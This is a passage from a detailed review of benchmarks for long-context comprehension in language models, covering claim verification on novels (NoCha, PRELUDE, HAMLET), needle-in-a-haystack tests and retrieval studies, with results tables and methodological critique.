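Whether excerpts are enough depends partly on how much of the book is needed to check a claim. Given 50 excerpts, GPT-4o got 11 of 15 sentence-level pairs right but only 24 of 58 whole-book pairs. The excerpts were also sorted by relevance instead of story order, which makes claims about what happened first harder to check.

### Correct labels with wrong explanations

Pair accuracy exposes some lucky answers, but a model can also judge a claim correctly for a reason unrelated to the book. To find such cases, three of the researchers checked the explanations for 293 claims that models had labelled correctly, drawn from seven books the three had read.

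| Model | Correct labels checked | Wrong explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 77 | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 22% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46 | 28% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60 | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41 | 66% |

In one false claim about Nora Roberts's *Inheritance*, Owen Poole is Trey's cousin. He is actually Sonya's cousin. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which isn't in the table, correctly labelled the claim false but gave the wrong reason. It treated Owen as Trey's cousin and wrongly objected that he wasn't actively trying to solve the mystery.

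GPT-4o made a worse error on a claim about Laura McHugh's *Safe and Sound*. It correctly said that a character named Grace does not call Levi to help her get rid of a body, but as proof it quoted a sentence in which Levi's brother grabs Grace by the neck. Neither the sentence nor the attack is in the book.

If these rates hold for NoCha as a whole, GPT-4o judged about 60% of single claims correctly and for a sound reason, compared with 77% when only the true or false label counts. Claude 3 Opus would be at 61%, level with GPT-4o instead of behind it. These figures are rough because the checked claims come from few books and no second person reviewed the researchers' judgments.

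A model's explanation may also not describe how it reached its verdict. The prompt asked for the explanation first, but 68% of Claude 3 Opus's explanations had the word "true" or "false" in the first sentence. In those cases, the model had probably chosen a label before writing any reasons. A wrong explanation still matters to an editor, who has little other evidence for deciding whether to trust the verdict.

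Quotations don't help with that decision. Claude 3 Opus's answers contained quotation marks about equally often when they were correct (49.8%) and when they were incorrect (50.0%). The quotations that the researchers looked up were genuine, but they can still be irrelevant.

### A private test and its public sample

Karpinska and colleagues have kept most of the claims private, partly because the novels are in copyright and partly so that developers can't train on the answers. They test new models themselves and post the scores on a leaderboard. In November 2024, according to a copy of the NoCha website, they added 164 pairs about 13 more books and used them to test the models that had beaten chance on the original set. They used only their best writers for the new pairs and asked them for more claims that depend on long stretches of text. Scores that include the added pairs therefore can't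 be compared directly with the 55.8% from summer 2024.

Secrecy keeps the labels, but not the novels, out of training data. It also prevents anyone else from checking the labels or studying the models' mistakes. Other groups have to use the public sample of 63 pairs about the four classics, the books most exposed to contamination.

That sample now measures little. *PRELUDE* (2025), by Yu, Chung and colleagues, describes it as largely solved. The best score the paper reports is from GPT-4o, which judged 80.2% of single claims correctly without seeing the books. It scored 73.8% when given 20 relevant passages.

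Li, Li and colleagues (2025) counted pairs on the same sample in *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding*. A version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters got 10 of the 63 right when it worked from ten retrieved passages. After Li and colleagues trained the model, partly on machine-made claims about novels, and gave it a summary of the whole book alongside the passages, it got 31 to 35 right, depending on the number of passages. GPT-4o got 33 with 50 excerpts in 2024, so the much smaller model did about as well on these four books. Neither result shows how a leading model of late 2026 would do on the private pairs, and the original scores are too old to show this either.

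### PRELUDE: does an invented past fit the novel?

Yu and colleagues wanted a test that would stay difficult even for a model that knew the book. They had the models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 invent events from earlier in the lives of 40 characters in 13 novels. The task is to judge whether each event is consistent with the book. No summary or essay can contain the answer, because the events are new.

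In one invented backstory, Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, goes to Goa as a Jesuit and becomes an expert on poisons by secretly studying an Indian medical text. The label is "contradict" because Faria never shows this expertise in the novel and doesn't speak Hindi, though no single sentence contradicts the story. In another invented backstory, he enters the University of Bologna at 12. This counts as consistent because it suits his character, though the novel doesn't mention it.

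Four people labelled 795 of these events. They labelled only events from novels they had read several times, and they consulted the text as they worked. Each event took about ten minutes. Agreement between them (kappa 0.78) was lower than for NoCha's claims, and some disagreements had no clear answer. In one, an invented birth date would make a monk about 120 years old in the story. Other characters in that novel are over 100 and still fight, so readers can reasonably disagree about whether 120 is too old.

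Three new people, again working on books they knew, then judged 100 of the events and gave the intended answer for 82%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 68.7%, while guessing would average 50%.

Yu and colleagues also checked the reasoning behind the answers given by people and six of the systems. This time, they counted an answer only if the argument for it was valid.

| Judge | Material | Correct answer | Correct answer with valid reasoning |
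|---|---|---|---|
| People who knew the books | The book | 82% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 69% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 65% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40 retrieved passages | 66% | 47% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Web search | 63% | 51% |

More than a third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct answers had faulty reasoning, compared with about one in 27 of people's correct answers. NoCha lacks this comparison because nobody checked its readers' explanations in the same way. People led the best model by 13 points on answers alone, and the best system by 28 points when reasoning was included.

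However, the people had the books, while none of the systems received a whole one. The systems worked from memory, from passages totaling about 20,000 tokens, or from the web, and the average book in the set is 408,000 tokens long. PRELUDE therefore doesn't show how well a model can judge these events when given the entire novel. Passages did not reliably help. With them, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 68.7% to 63.3%, and models in general became more likely to find contradictions, often over minor details. GPT-4o also became too likely to reject true claims when given only excerpts of the NoCha novels.

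### Films judged from memory

Zaranis, Farinhas and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?*, applied NoCha's paired design to films. Their test, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026 as *Movie Facts and Fibs*, has 868 pairs about 53 films. They picked old public-domain films with few online reviews so that models would be less likely to know the plots. Twenty-six people watched the films and wrote the pairs, concentrating on memorable moments. Other viewers tested the claims, and the researchers dropped 104 pairs that were ambiguous, badly worded or too concerned with small details.

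For the human baseline, one person watched each film and then judged its claims from memory, without notes or a second viewing. Unlike NoCha, this test covers every pair and reports both measures for people and models.

| Judge | Single claims right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 90.5% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.8% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 49.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave both claims the same verdict in 32% of contradictory pairs, and the viewers did so in 13%, calculated the same way as for NoCha. Like NoCha's readers, the viewers could notice when two claims contradicted each other. Gemini's rate is lower than GPT-4o's 42% on the novels, but the material is too different for the comparison to show that models had improved.

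The models received the subtitles and still frames from across the film. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 58.9% of pairs right from the subtitles alone and 37.9% from the frames alone, so most of its information about the story came from the dialogue. For about one pair in eight, the writers had marked the scene that shows whether the claim is true. On those pairs, most models did better with frames from that scene than with frames from the whole film, much as Claude 3 Opus did better with one story than with the collection.

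The viewers' 84.1% probably understates what informed people can do, because the viewers could not look anything up. In PRELUDE, people had the book, but many of their mistakes still came from overlooked details, which Yu and colleagues attribute to tiredness and imperfect memory.

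## Needle tests: finding a planted sentence in a long text

Unlike NoCha, which needed people who had read the novels, a needle test needs only a short program that hides a sentence in a long text and then asks a model about it. This makes needle tests among the cheapest substitutes for informed readers, but they are also easy to pass. By 2024, most models could find a single planted sentence almost every time, including one model that did worse than chance on readers' claims about novels.

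### Kamradt's test

The best-known needle test is *Needle In A Haystack* (Kamradt, 2023). The haystack is a series of essays by the investor Paul Graham, joined and cut to a chosen length. The needle is a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. The program inserts the needle at a chosen depth, from 0% (the start of the text) to 100% (the end). It then gives the model the whole text and asks, "What is the most fun thing to do in San Francisco?" Another model grades the answer. The program repeats this for other depths and lengths, producing a grid of scores with one cell for each combination.

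Kamradt tested GPT-4 on November 8, 2023, at 15 depths and 15 lengths from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. In the published grid, *LLM Context Length Testing*, 27 of the 225 cells are below 100%, including seven at 0%. The failures began in long texts when the planted sentence was 10% to 50% of the way down. Two weeks later, Kamradt tested Claude 2.1 on a finer grid of 35 depths and 35 lengths, up to 200,000 tokens. The model's accuracy fell steadily as the text grew.

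A needle test takes little work because the tester already knows the answer. The tester can also vary the needle's depth and the text's length while keeping the needle and the question the same. With a claim about *Yellowface*, the tester can't move the scene that settles it to the middle of the book to see whether a model then misses it. Comparing questions about the middle of the novel with questions about the end doesn't help much, because the questions differ in difficulty as well as position. If the needle is invented, a model also can't answer from memory.

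A rerun casts doubt on these scores. *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, used the same needle and essays to retest the depths and lengths where GPT-4 had failed. GPT-4 found the needle in all 49 combinations tested. The post attributes the earlier failures to a software library that sat between the test program and the model. But the rerun didn't include the library version for comparison, so a change in the model could also explain the difference. A second needle, about Amazon's revenue in 2022, gave the same result, but this is weaker evidence because the figure is real and GPT-4 may have known it.

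Claude 2.1's score depended on a few words in the prompt. Willison (2023), in *6th December 2023*, reports that Anthropic raised the score from 27% to 98% on its own version of the test by having the answer begin with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:". The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context prompt hack shows the weirdness of LLMs* attributes the low score to the model's tendency not to answer from one sentence that seems out of place. If so, Claude 2.1 could usually find the sentence but often did not use it.

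### More needles, tracing and counting

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaced the sandwich test with 13 tasks that a program can generate at any length. Eight are needle tests in which a sentence assigns a "magic number" to a word, and the model has to give that number. Some versions add decoys, which assign numbers to other words, and in the hardest one the haystack consists entirely of decoys. Others require the model to collect several numbers.

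In the tracing task, statements such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 are scattered through the text, and the model has to list every variable that equals 12345. Hsieh and colleagues intend this as a simple stand-in for following a character whom a text refers to in different ways. In two counting tasks, the model has to pick out the most common words in a long list. These stand in for summarising, because the relevant material is spread over the whole text. The last two tasks use ordinary questions, and the paragraph that answers each one is hidden among unrelated paragraphs.

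Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Their pass mark was the score of an older model, Llama 2 7B, at 4,000 tokens. All 17 models had claimed limits of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half passed at that length. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed at every length, while almost all the others fell below the mark before reaching their claimed limits.

RULER was still hard for some reasoning models in 2025. According to *LoongRL* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini's score fell from 96.6% at 4,000 tokens to 65.4% at 128,000, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 98.5% to 85.1%.

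### Needles that share no words with the question

The question in Kamradt's test repeats "thing to do in San Francisco" from the needle, so a model can find the sentence by matching words. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed this clue. In one of its needles, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Answering it requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder question names Saxony, the state that Dresden is in. About 90% of the words in Kamradt's question also appear in the needle, compared with 7% for *NOLIMA*'s questions.

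Modarressi and colleagues built their haystacks from short snippets of ten books and removed anything that could suggest another answer. They placed each of 58 needle-and-question pairs at 26 depths in each of five haystacks, for a total of 7,540 tests at each text length. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% in short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 87.6% to 29.8%. Ten of the 12 models lost more than half of their short-text score.

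The starting scores are slightly inflated, which exaggerates the declines, because Modarressi and colleagues took the best result from three short lengths for each needle. Jamba 1.5 Mini starts at 92.4% by this method but scored only 76.3% at 1,000 tokens. The declines from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens are still large for every model.

This version is closer to checking claims about a novel, because a summary rarely repeats the book's wording. For example, the FABLES claim that Alex and Jack bond over shared experiences has no matching sentence in *The Guest*. BM25, which searches for passages that share words with the claim, has the same weakness.

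### When every sentence matters

Most of the text in the tests described so far is padding. *NEEDLECHAIN* (Moon and Lim, 2025) removes it. One sentence gives a person's weekly pay, and each of the others links two people, for example by saying that one earns twice as much as another. The model must use every sentence to work out the last person's pay. In a forward chain, each sentence builds on the one before it. A backward chain presents the same sentences in reverse, and a mixed chain shuffles them. For comparison, Moon and Lim also built an ordinary needle test in which every sentence states one person's pay outright.

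The table gives the results for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

| Sentences | Approximate tokens | Ordinary needle test | Forward chain | Mixed chain | Backward chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 91.5% |
| 20 | 200 | 99.5% | 94.0% | 86.0% | 65.0% |
| 50 | 500 | 99.5% | 80.5% | 46.5% | 13.5% |
| 200 | 2,000 | 99.5% | 47.5% | 4.5% | 1.5% |

GPT-4o also had trouble with backward chains, getting 78.5% right with only 20 sentences. Neither model ran out of room in its context window, since 2,000 tokens is about 2% of the length of an average novel in NoCha.

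Bad arithmetic could explain some of these failures. Moon and Lim attribute most errors at 50 sentences to miscalculation, but that category includes every error other than formatting failures and skipped sentences. Letting a model write code should prevent arithmetic mistakes, but it lowered the model's score on forward chains of that length from 76.5% to 74.0%. As the number of sentences grew, models increasingly left people out of their working. The test still demands more than checking a plot summary does, because someone who remembers a novel well would need pencil and paper to follow 200 linked salaries.

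### Telling similar requests apart

In MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), the long text is a conversation in which a user repeatedly asks for poems, essays and other pieces, and the model then has to reproduce one of them. In OpenAI's version, several of the requests are the same, so the model might have to return the third of eight poems on one topic. Finding a poem on that topic is easy, but the model also has to track which one came third. A verifier faces a similar problem when a claim concerns the second of five quarrels between a couple in a novel.

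In *Context Is Not Comprehension*, Pan and Williams (2025) compare scores on the version with eight similar requests in about 8,000 tokens with scores on their own test. Their test hides a nested sum in a story of about 10,000 tokens and never states the intermediate results.

| Model | MRCR | Sum hidden in a story | Same sum without the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.0% | 55.3% | 100% |
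| o4-mini | 63.6% | 48.1% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.3% | 49.1% | 100% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 51.6% | 47.2% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.6% | 32.2% | 38.6% |

The two tests rank the models almost identically, but the top four models' scores span 34 points on MRCR and only eight on the hidden sums. GPT-4.1's low score on the hidden sums is weak evidence of how well it handles long texts, because it could rarely do the sums even when they weren't hidden in a story.

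### Establishing that something is absent

All of these needles are in the text, unlike Patricia's supposed confrontation with June, which is not in *Yellowface*. Two tests from 2026 require models to establish that something is missing.

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) tests models on a list of random words about 128,000 tokens long. The basic task is to find five consecutive words that meet certain conditions, such as containing particular letters. In another version, the model has to find every such sequence. The list still contains only one, so the correct answer is the same, but the model also has to rule out the rest of the list. Most of the models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were much less accurate on this version, but Claude Opus 4.6 was considerably more accurate.

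Tran and Saparov (2026), in *GraphNIAH*, tested newer models in October 2026. The 200,000-token text mixes descriptions of scientific papers and their reference lists with unrelated material. The model has to decide whether a chain of citations connects one paper to another, choose which of several papers is connected in this way, or count all the papers that are. The chains start from papers published after March 2026 so that the models would not know them from training.

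Gemini 3.8 Flash got 83% to 87% of questions right when the chain involved up to 16 papers and 59% when it involved 32. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 75% with eight papers to 54% with 32. On yes-or-no questions with at least 16 papers, both GPT-5.6 models and all three Qwen3.5 models answered "no" almost every time. Four of the eight models never got a count right.

A variation of the test suggests why. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model from the same family as Sol, got 68% of the multiple-choice questions right. When Tran and Saparov added the option "none of these", which was always wrong, Luna's score dropped to 14%, and it wrote about half as much before answering. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score stayed at 97%. Luna seems to stop searching early when it can answer that no connection exists.

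A verifier with this tendency would catch most false claims but also reject many true ones. This could explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected both claims in 42% of NoCha pairs, though reading the claims strictly could have the same effect.

Length mattered less. Between 200,000 and 922,000 tokens, Luna's accuracy barely changed and Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 71% to 60%. Each setting had at most 100 questions, so even that drop could be due to chance. Citation chains are a narrow kind of text, and none of the eight models belongs to the GPT-6 family, so the results don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 can establish that an event is missing from a novel.

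### Needle scores beside readers' claims

Karpinska and colleagues compared NoCha scores with published RULER scores for the five models that had both. The RULER scores are for texts of 128,000 tokens, close to the length of an average NoCha novel. Karpinska and colleagues also tried a simpler prompt, which asked only for a verdict, on the three models with downloadable weights.

| Model | RULER | NoCha pairs right | NoCha, simpler prompt |
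|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94.4% | 48.1% | not reported |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 81.2% | 40.2% | not reported |
| Command R | 76.0% | 19.6% | 22.5% |
| Command R+ | 63.1% | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Phi-3-mini | 43.3% | 9.3% | 14.5% |

With the standard prompt, the models rank in the same order on both tests. Two unrelated rankings would be identical one time in 120. With the simpler prompt, Command R+ and Phi-3-mini swap places. Two unrelated rankings would match at least this closely five times in 120, so the agreement is probably not due to chance.

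It still doesn't show that RULER and NoCha measure the same thing. The five models range from Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, to one of Google's strongest models of the time, and almost any test of language ability would rank those two at opposite ends. The order of the bottom three also means little, because all three scored below chance, and differences between such scores may reflect how strongly each model is biased towards one answer rather than how well it followed the book.

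The comparison has other weaknesses. The RULER column uses a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, while the NoCha column uses one from April 2024. The models also judged different numbers of pairs, from 247 for Phi-3-mini with the standard prompt to 617 for GPT-4 Turbo.

The gap between the two sets of scores is more informative, but the table exaggerates it by counting pairs of claims. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 72% of single claims correctly, which is 22 points below its RULER score instead of 46. However, guessing gets half of single claims right and almost nothing on most of RULER. On single claims, Gemini got 44% of the way from chance to a perfect score, and GPT-4 Turbo got 36%. Gemini's RULER score of 94.4% is therefore far higher than the share of claims about a novel that it would judge correctly.

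The plain needle test is even less useful for telling models apart. GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% and Command R scored 98%, but GPT-4 Turbo got twice as many NoCha pairs right. Karpinska and colleagues point out that a needle is easy to spot because it is unrelated to the text around it, like a sentence about sandwiches in an essay on start-ups. The sentence that refutes a claim about a novel doesn't stand out in this way because it is part of the story.

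### Comparisons with more models and tasks

Five models are too few to measure how well needle scores predict anything. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested 59 models on seven kinds of task, including answering questions about novels, summarising, and writing answers with citations. It reported rank correlations for 35 of them at 128,000 tokens. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

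The plain needle test's correlation with each kind of realistic task was 0.8 or lower, and the RULER average's was below 0.85. Yen and colleagues call the plain test's correlations weak. This seems reasonable even for values near 0.8, because the 35 models vary so much in quality that a high correlation is easy to get. Most models scored close to either 0% or 100% on the plain test, so it could separate working models from broken ones but could not rank the working ones.

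Some of their results at 128,000 tokens show the problem. The questions column covers factual questions whose answers are hidden among related passages, and the ranking column covers sorting passages by relevance.

| Model | Plain needle test | Questions | Ranking | Answers with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 100% | 70.2 | 50.0 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 56.2 | 24.5 | 7.5 |
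| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 59.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2% | 71.1 | 59.7 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2 57B | 36.0% | 12.7 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

Three models with perfect needle scores range from 2.9 to 44.3 on answers with citations. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 57B have almost the same poor needle score, although Gemini is the best of the five models at answering questions and ranking, and Qwen2 is the worst. Gemini also scored 94.4% on RULER at this length, so something about the set-up probably caused its low needle score.

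Harder needle tests, especially those with decoys around the needle, were better at predicting performance on realistic tasks. Questions whose answer is hidden among passages on related subjects predicted it better still. These questions are almost as easy to prepare as needle tests because they reuse existing questions and Wikipedia passages, and Yen and colleagues recommend them for quick checks while a model is in development.

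Later work is consistent with this. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) reports that models developed with needle tests as a guide got perfect needle scores but had major weaknesses on three HELMET tasks. *Uncertainty-gated selection for block-sparse attention* (2026) cites HELMET's finding that such tests don't predict performance on realistic tasks, but still uses RULER's needle tests as one of its main measures, alongside more realistic ones.

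HELMET scores its tasks automatically, so it doesn't establish how needle scores relate to the judgments of people who know a text. For summaries of novels, GPT-4o compares the model's summary with a reference summary instead of the book. In a sample, people agreed well with GPT-4o about whether the reference supported a summary's content (kappa 0.91). But GPT-4o would still count a true statement against the model if the reference left it out.

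### When the model finds the evidence and still fails

Needle tests rest on the assumption that a model that can find the relevant passage can also use it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They used short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, as well as an exercise in summing three of 50 listed numbers. They put the facts of each problem at the start of the text and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays in between. In a separate run, they had the model recite the facts and the question, and counted a recitation as correct only if every word matched.

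Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, the same number as without padding. Its accuracy in solving them still fell by 24.2%, which a needle test would not have detected because it only measures whether a model can find the text.

The essays might have distracted the models, so Du, Tian and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces, but accuracy still fell. They then blocked the models from attending to the padding, so that only the distance between the facts and the question differed from the short version. With 30,000 blocked tokens, Llama's score on the sums dropped from 97% to 47%, and Mistral 7B's from 66% to 32%. This is the strongest result in the study, because neither distraction nor a failure to pick out the right passage can explain it.

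The evidence for "perfect retrieval" comes only from these two small models, because Du, Tian and colleagues didn't measure recitation in the three commercial models, which sometimes refused to recite. With blank padding, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still got every sum right, and Gemini's mathematics score rose by 6 points at 30,000 tokens. Claude's general-knowledge score fell by 68 points, but the data for Claude need checking because its results for sums and for programming are identical at every length, which looks like a copying error. The study shows that length alone can reduce performance, but not that it does so by much in the strongest models.

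Models did better when they first wrote out the relevant facts, then solved the problem from those notes without the long text. Mistral's score on mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of padding rose from 35.5% to 66.7%, and GPT-4o gained up to four points on RULER's questions. A verifier could similarly copy out the evidence for a claim and judge the claim from the copy. That could work when one passage settles the claim, but for a claim about the whole book, the copy would leave out too much, as often happened with the quotations that FABLES readers picked out.

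Length may also help explain why Claude 3 Opus judged more NoCha claims correctly when it had one story instead of the whole collection. But the other stories could have distracted it or made the right passage harder to find, and that experiment can't separate these three effects.

### What a failed needle test is good for

Yen and colleagues criticize needle tests but call harder versions a "useful sanity check" during development. A model that can't find one sentence in a novel can't be relied on to check a claim that depends on several, so a failure can rule it out as a verifier before anyone pays readers to test it. A pass shows only that the model has one of the abilities it needs.

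The grid also shows where in a text a model fails. If a verifier keeps missing needles in the second quarter of texts longer than 100,000 tokens, its verdicts on events from that part of a long novel deserve less trust. An average score on readers' claims would not reveal this weakness, and readers would have to write hundreds of claims about each part of a book to find it.

A failure is informative only if the model could not find the sentence. Changing the prompt raised Claude 2.1's score from 27% to 98%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did well on harder tasks at lengths where it scored 36% on the plain needle test. Rejecting either model for its low needle score would have been a mistake. Rerunning the failed cells with a different prompt and needle takes little work, and reading some of the wrong answers would show whether the model missed the sentence or found it but did not use it.

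## HAMLET and SagaScale: checking against part of the book or all of it

A checker that loses track of long texts can be given less to read. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) took this approach in HAMLET, a test presented in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*. A model reads a whole novel and answers a question about it, and a checker then compares the answer with only the 4,000 tokens that the question came from. The checker agreed with three graduate students 91.6% of the time on whether a sentence was supported. The students probably hadn't read the novels either. If so, the figure measures only agreement about an excerpt and isn't evidence that the checker can replace people who have read the book.

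### How HAMLET scores an answer

Deng and colleagues cut 16 novels, most of them published in December 2024 or January 2025, into 407 consecutive pieces. For each piece, GPT-4o wrote two trees of key facts, one about the plot and one about themes and meaning. The roots sum up the piece, the branches give its main developments and the leaves give details. GPT-4o then reviewed the trees and removed about 22% of the facts, mostly because they were unsupported, subjective or trivial, leaving 22,333 facts. Finally, it wrote one question for each tree, 814 in all.

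Six models answered all the questions and two more answered 316 of them, each with the whole novel in view. GPT-4o scored the answers for recall and faithfulness at each level of the tree:

Recall = key facts at that level that the answer contains / all key facts at that level in the tree

Faithfulness = sentences at that level that the piece supports / all sentences at that level in the answer

A sentence takes its level from the key fact it matches, and sentences that match none form a fourth group.

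In chapter 18 of *Great Expectations*, the lawyer Jaggers tells Pip, a blacksmith's apprentice, that he will come into a fortune. Suppose the tree has one root (Pip will come into a fortune), two branches (Jaggers brings the news; the giver's name is a secret) and four leaves (Pip must keep his name; Matthew Pocket may tutor him; Jaggers leaves him twenty guineas; the blacksmith refuses payment for losing an apprentice). A model answers, "Pip will come into a fortune. Jaggers brings the news. Matthew Pocket may tutor Pip. The money comes from a convict, Magwitch."

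Recall is 1 of 1 for the root, 1 of 2 for the branches and 1 of 4 for the leaves, which makes 3 of 7 overall, or 43%. Faithfulness is 3 of 4, or 75%. The last sentence fails because nothing in the piece connects the money with Magwitch, although Pip learns in chapter 39 that it is true.

Recall suits this design because checking whether an answer contains a fact from the piece doesn't require the rest of the book. It also measures omissions, which the claim labels in FABLES could not. On average, the six models included about 86% of roots, half of branches and a fifth of leaves. A good summary would leave out many of a tree's roughly 16 leaves, so the low figure for leaves is not necessarily a fault.

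The faithfulness scores are harder to interpret. Only 55% of sentences passed for plot questions and 58% for questions about themes. GPT-4o, which was given only the excerpt, classed 95% of the errors as information not found in the text. Some of those sentences must be inventions, but others could be correct and drawn from elsewhere in the novel, like the one about Magwitch. Deng and colleagues don't report rechecking them against the whole books, so we can't tell from the scores how often the models misreported the story.

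### What the three students had read

The three students specialised in language technology and had near-native English. They first checked 1,185 of the key facts and found that GPT-4o's decisions to keep or remove them were right about 96% of the time. They then reviewed all 814 questions and judged all of them natural and 98.2% of them answerable from the piece. Finally, they labelled 600 cases for each of the two scoring tasks, settling disagreements by discussion. Deng and colleagues compared these labels with those of four checkers, including FineSurE, an earlier method that HAMLET adapts, and crowd workers, whose label was the majority verdict of three people on Mechanical Turk.

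| Checker | Text it received | Is the key fact in the answer? | Is the sentence supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Piece | 98.1% | 91.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | Piece | 94.3% | 64.3% |
| Crowd workers | Piece | 86.8% | 67.8% |
| FineSurE with GPT-4o | Whole novel | not applicable | 52.9% |

The crowd workers saw only the piece, and the students most likely did too. The paper describes the students' pay and qualifications but never mentions that they read the 16 novels, which would have taken each of them about 80 hours at ordinary reading speed. One stated aim of HAMLET is also to spare human checkers the full text. The paper does, however, define a faithful sentence as one that "the source document" supports, which could mean the novel.

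In that case, the comparison with FineSurE is unfair. A checker with all of *Great Expectations* would accept the sentence about Magwitch, and that verdict would count as a mistake under the students' label. FineSurE's 52.9% is close to what guessing would score, since about half of the sentences were faithful by GPT-4o's count. But some of its apparent errors may be correct verdicts. People who had read the novels could settle this by judging the sentences on which the two methods disagree.

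The comparison with crowd workers is fairer because they had the same text as GPT-4o. It suggests that GPT-4o is much more reliable than a majority vote of three crowd workers at checking a sentence against an excerpt. Using excerpts also cut the cost of evaluation from $10.50 to $0.53, a factor of about 20, although the paper reports a factor of 25.

Deng and colleagues don't rely on people who know the books because, they argue, such readers judge from memory and can verify only surface-level content. They name FABLES as an example. Memory does fail, as it did for the NoCha reader who got the length of an engagement wrong. But Deng and colleagues overlook that the readers Kim and colleagues hired for FABLES had the searchable text in front of them. These readers could look up a detail they had forgotten, and they also knew what happened in the other chapters.

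### A claim that a later chapter overturns

When Pip hears of his fortune in Dickens's *Great Expectations*, he is sure it comes from Miss Havisham, the rich recluse whose house he visits. He tells the reader that "Miss Havisham was going to make my fortune on a grand scale". A verifier might have to check the claim "Miss Havisham pays for Pip to become a gentleman" using only the text it receives.

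A verifier with only this piece of chapter 18 would probably accept the claim that Miss Havisham is paying, because the narrator states it as fact. It would also reject the true claim that Magwitch pays. Agreement with people who saw the same piece would not reveal either mistake. Only rewording the claim helps. "Pip believes that Miss Havisham is paying" is true in chapter 18, and it is still true of that chapter once the reader has finished chapter 39.

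Some contradictions are harder to resolve. *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which a narrator is about to sign a wonderful offer from some businessmen when a judge calls them scammers. Without more of the story, nobody can tell whether to believe the narrator or the judge. A verifier that found both statements would still have to decide whether the judge's overturns the narrator's.

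Serial fiction uses such reversals too. *Narrative World Model* (Saifullah, Kornmaier and colleagues, 2026) describes a serial in which chapter 1 blames the heroine's childhood obesity on an accidental hormone prescription. In chapter 11, an antagonist confesses that the prescription was sabotage, meant to spoil her chances of marriage.

### Finding one passage is easier than finding them all

Retrieval may give the verifier the later chapter. But a search for Pip, Miss Havisham and "gentleman" would match many passages, because Pip holds his mistaken belief for twenty chapters. It could miss the scene where Magwitch says he has made a gentleman of Pip, because he doesn't mention Miss Havisham there. If the search returns only earlier passages, the verifier gets several that support the false claim and none that contradict it.

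Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, measured how often a search misses part of the evidence. They used 50 questions about a collection of 609 news articles. Answering each question requires two to four facts from different articles. The ten best-matching passages contained at least one of the needed facts for 82% of the questions, but all the needed facts for only 19%.

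GPT-5 answered 60% of the questions correctly from those ten passages, and 86% when it received every article it needed, mixed with 20 others. Banerjee and colleagues point out that this comparison favours the longer text, because it was certain to include the right articles. In a fairer test, they gave both methods the same 11 scientific papers. All five models still scored higher with the full papers than with retrieved paragraphs, by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the test had only 38 answerable questions.

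The gap was far larger for the serials. Saifullah and colleagues had models write and screen 176 questions about five of them. Each question needed evidence from at least two chapters. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 17.6% correctly with standard retrieval, 85.2% when given all the chapters up to the question's point in the story (about 80,000 tokens), and 100% when given only the chapters that held the evidence.

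Two of these figures partly reflect how the questions were chosen. Saifullah and colleagues had removed any question that the single best-matching passage could answer, which lowers the score for retrieval. The same Claude model had screened the questions and their answers against the evidence, which makes the 100% less surprising. The 85.2% is more informative, because Claude could answer all of the questions from the right chapters but failed on about one in seven when it received those chapters along with the others.

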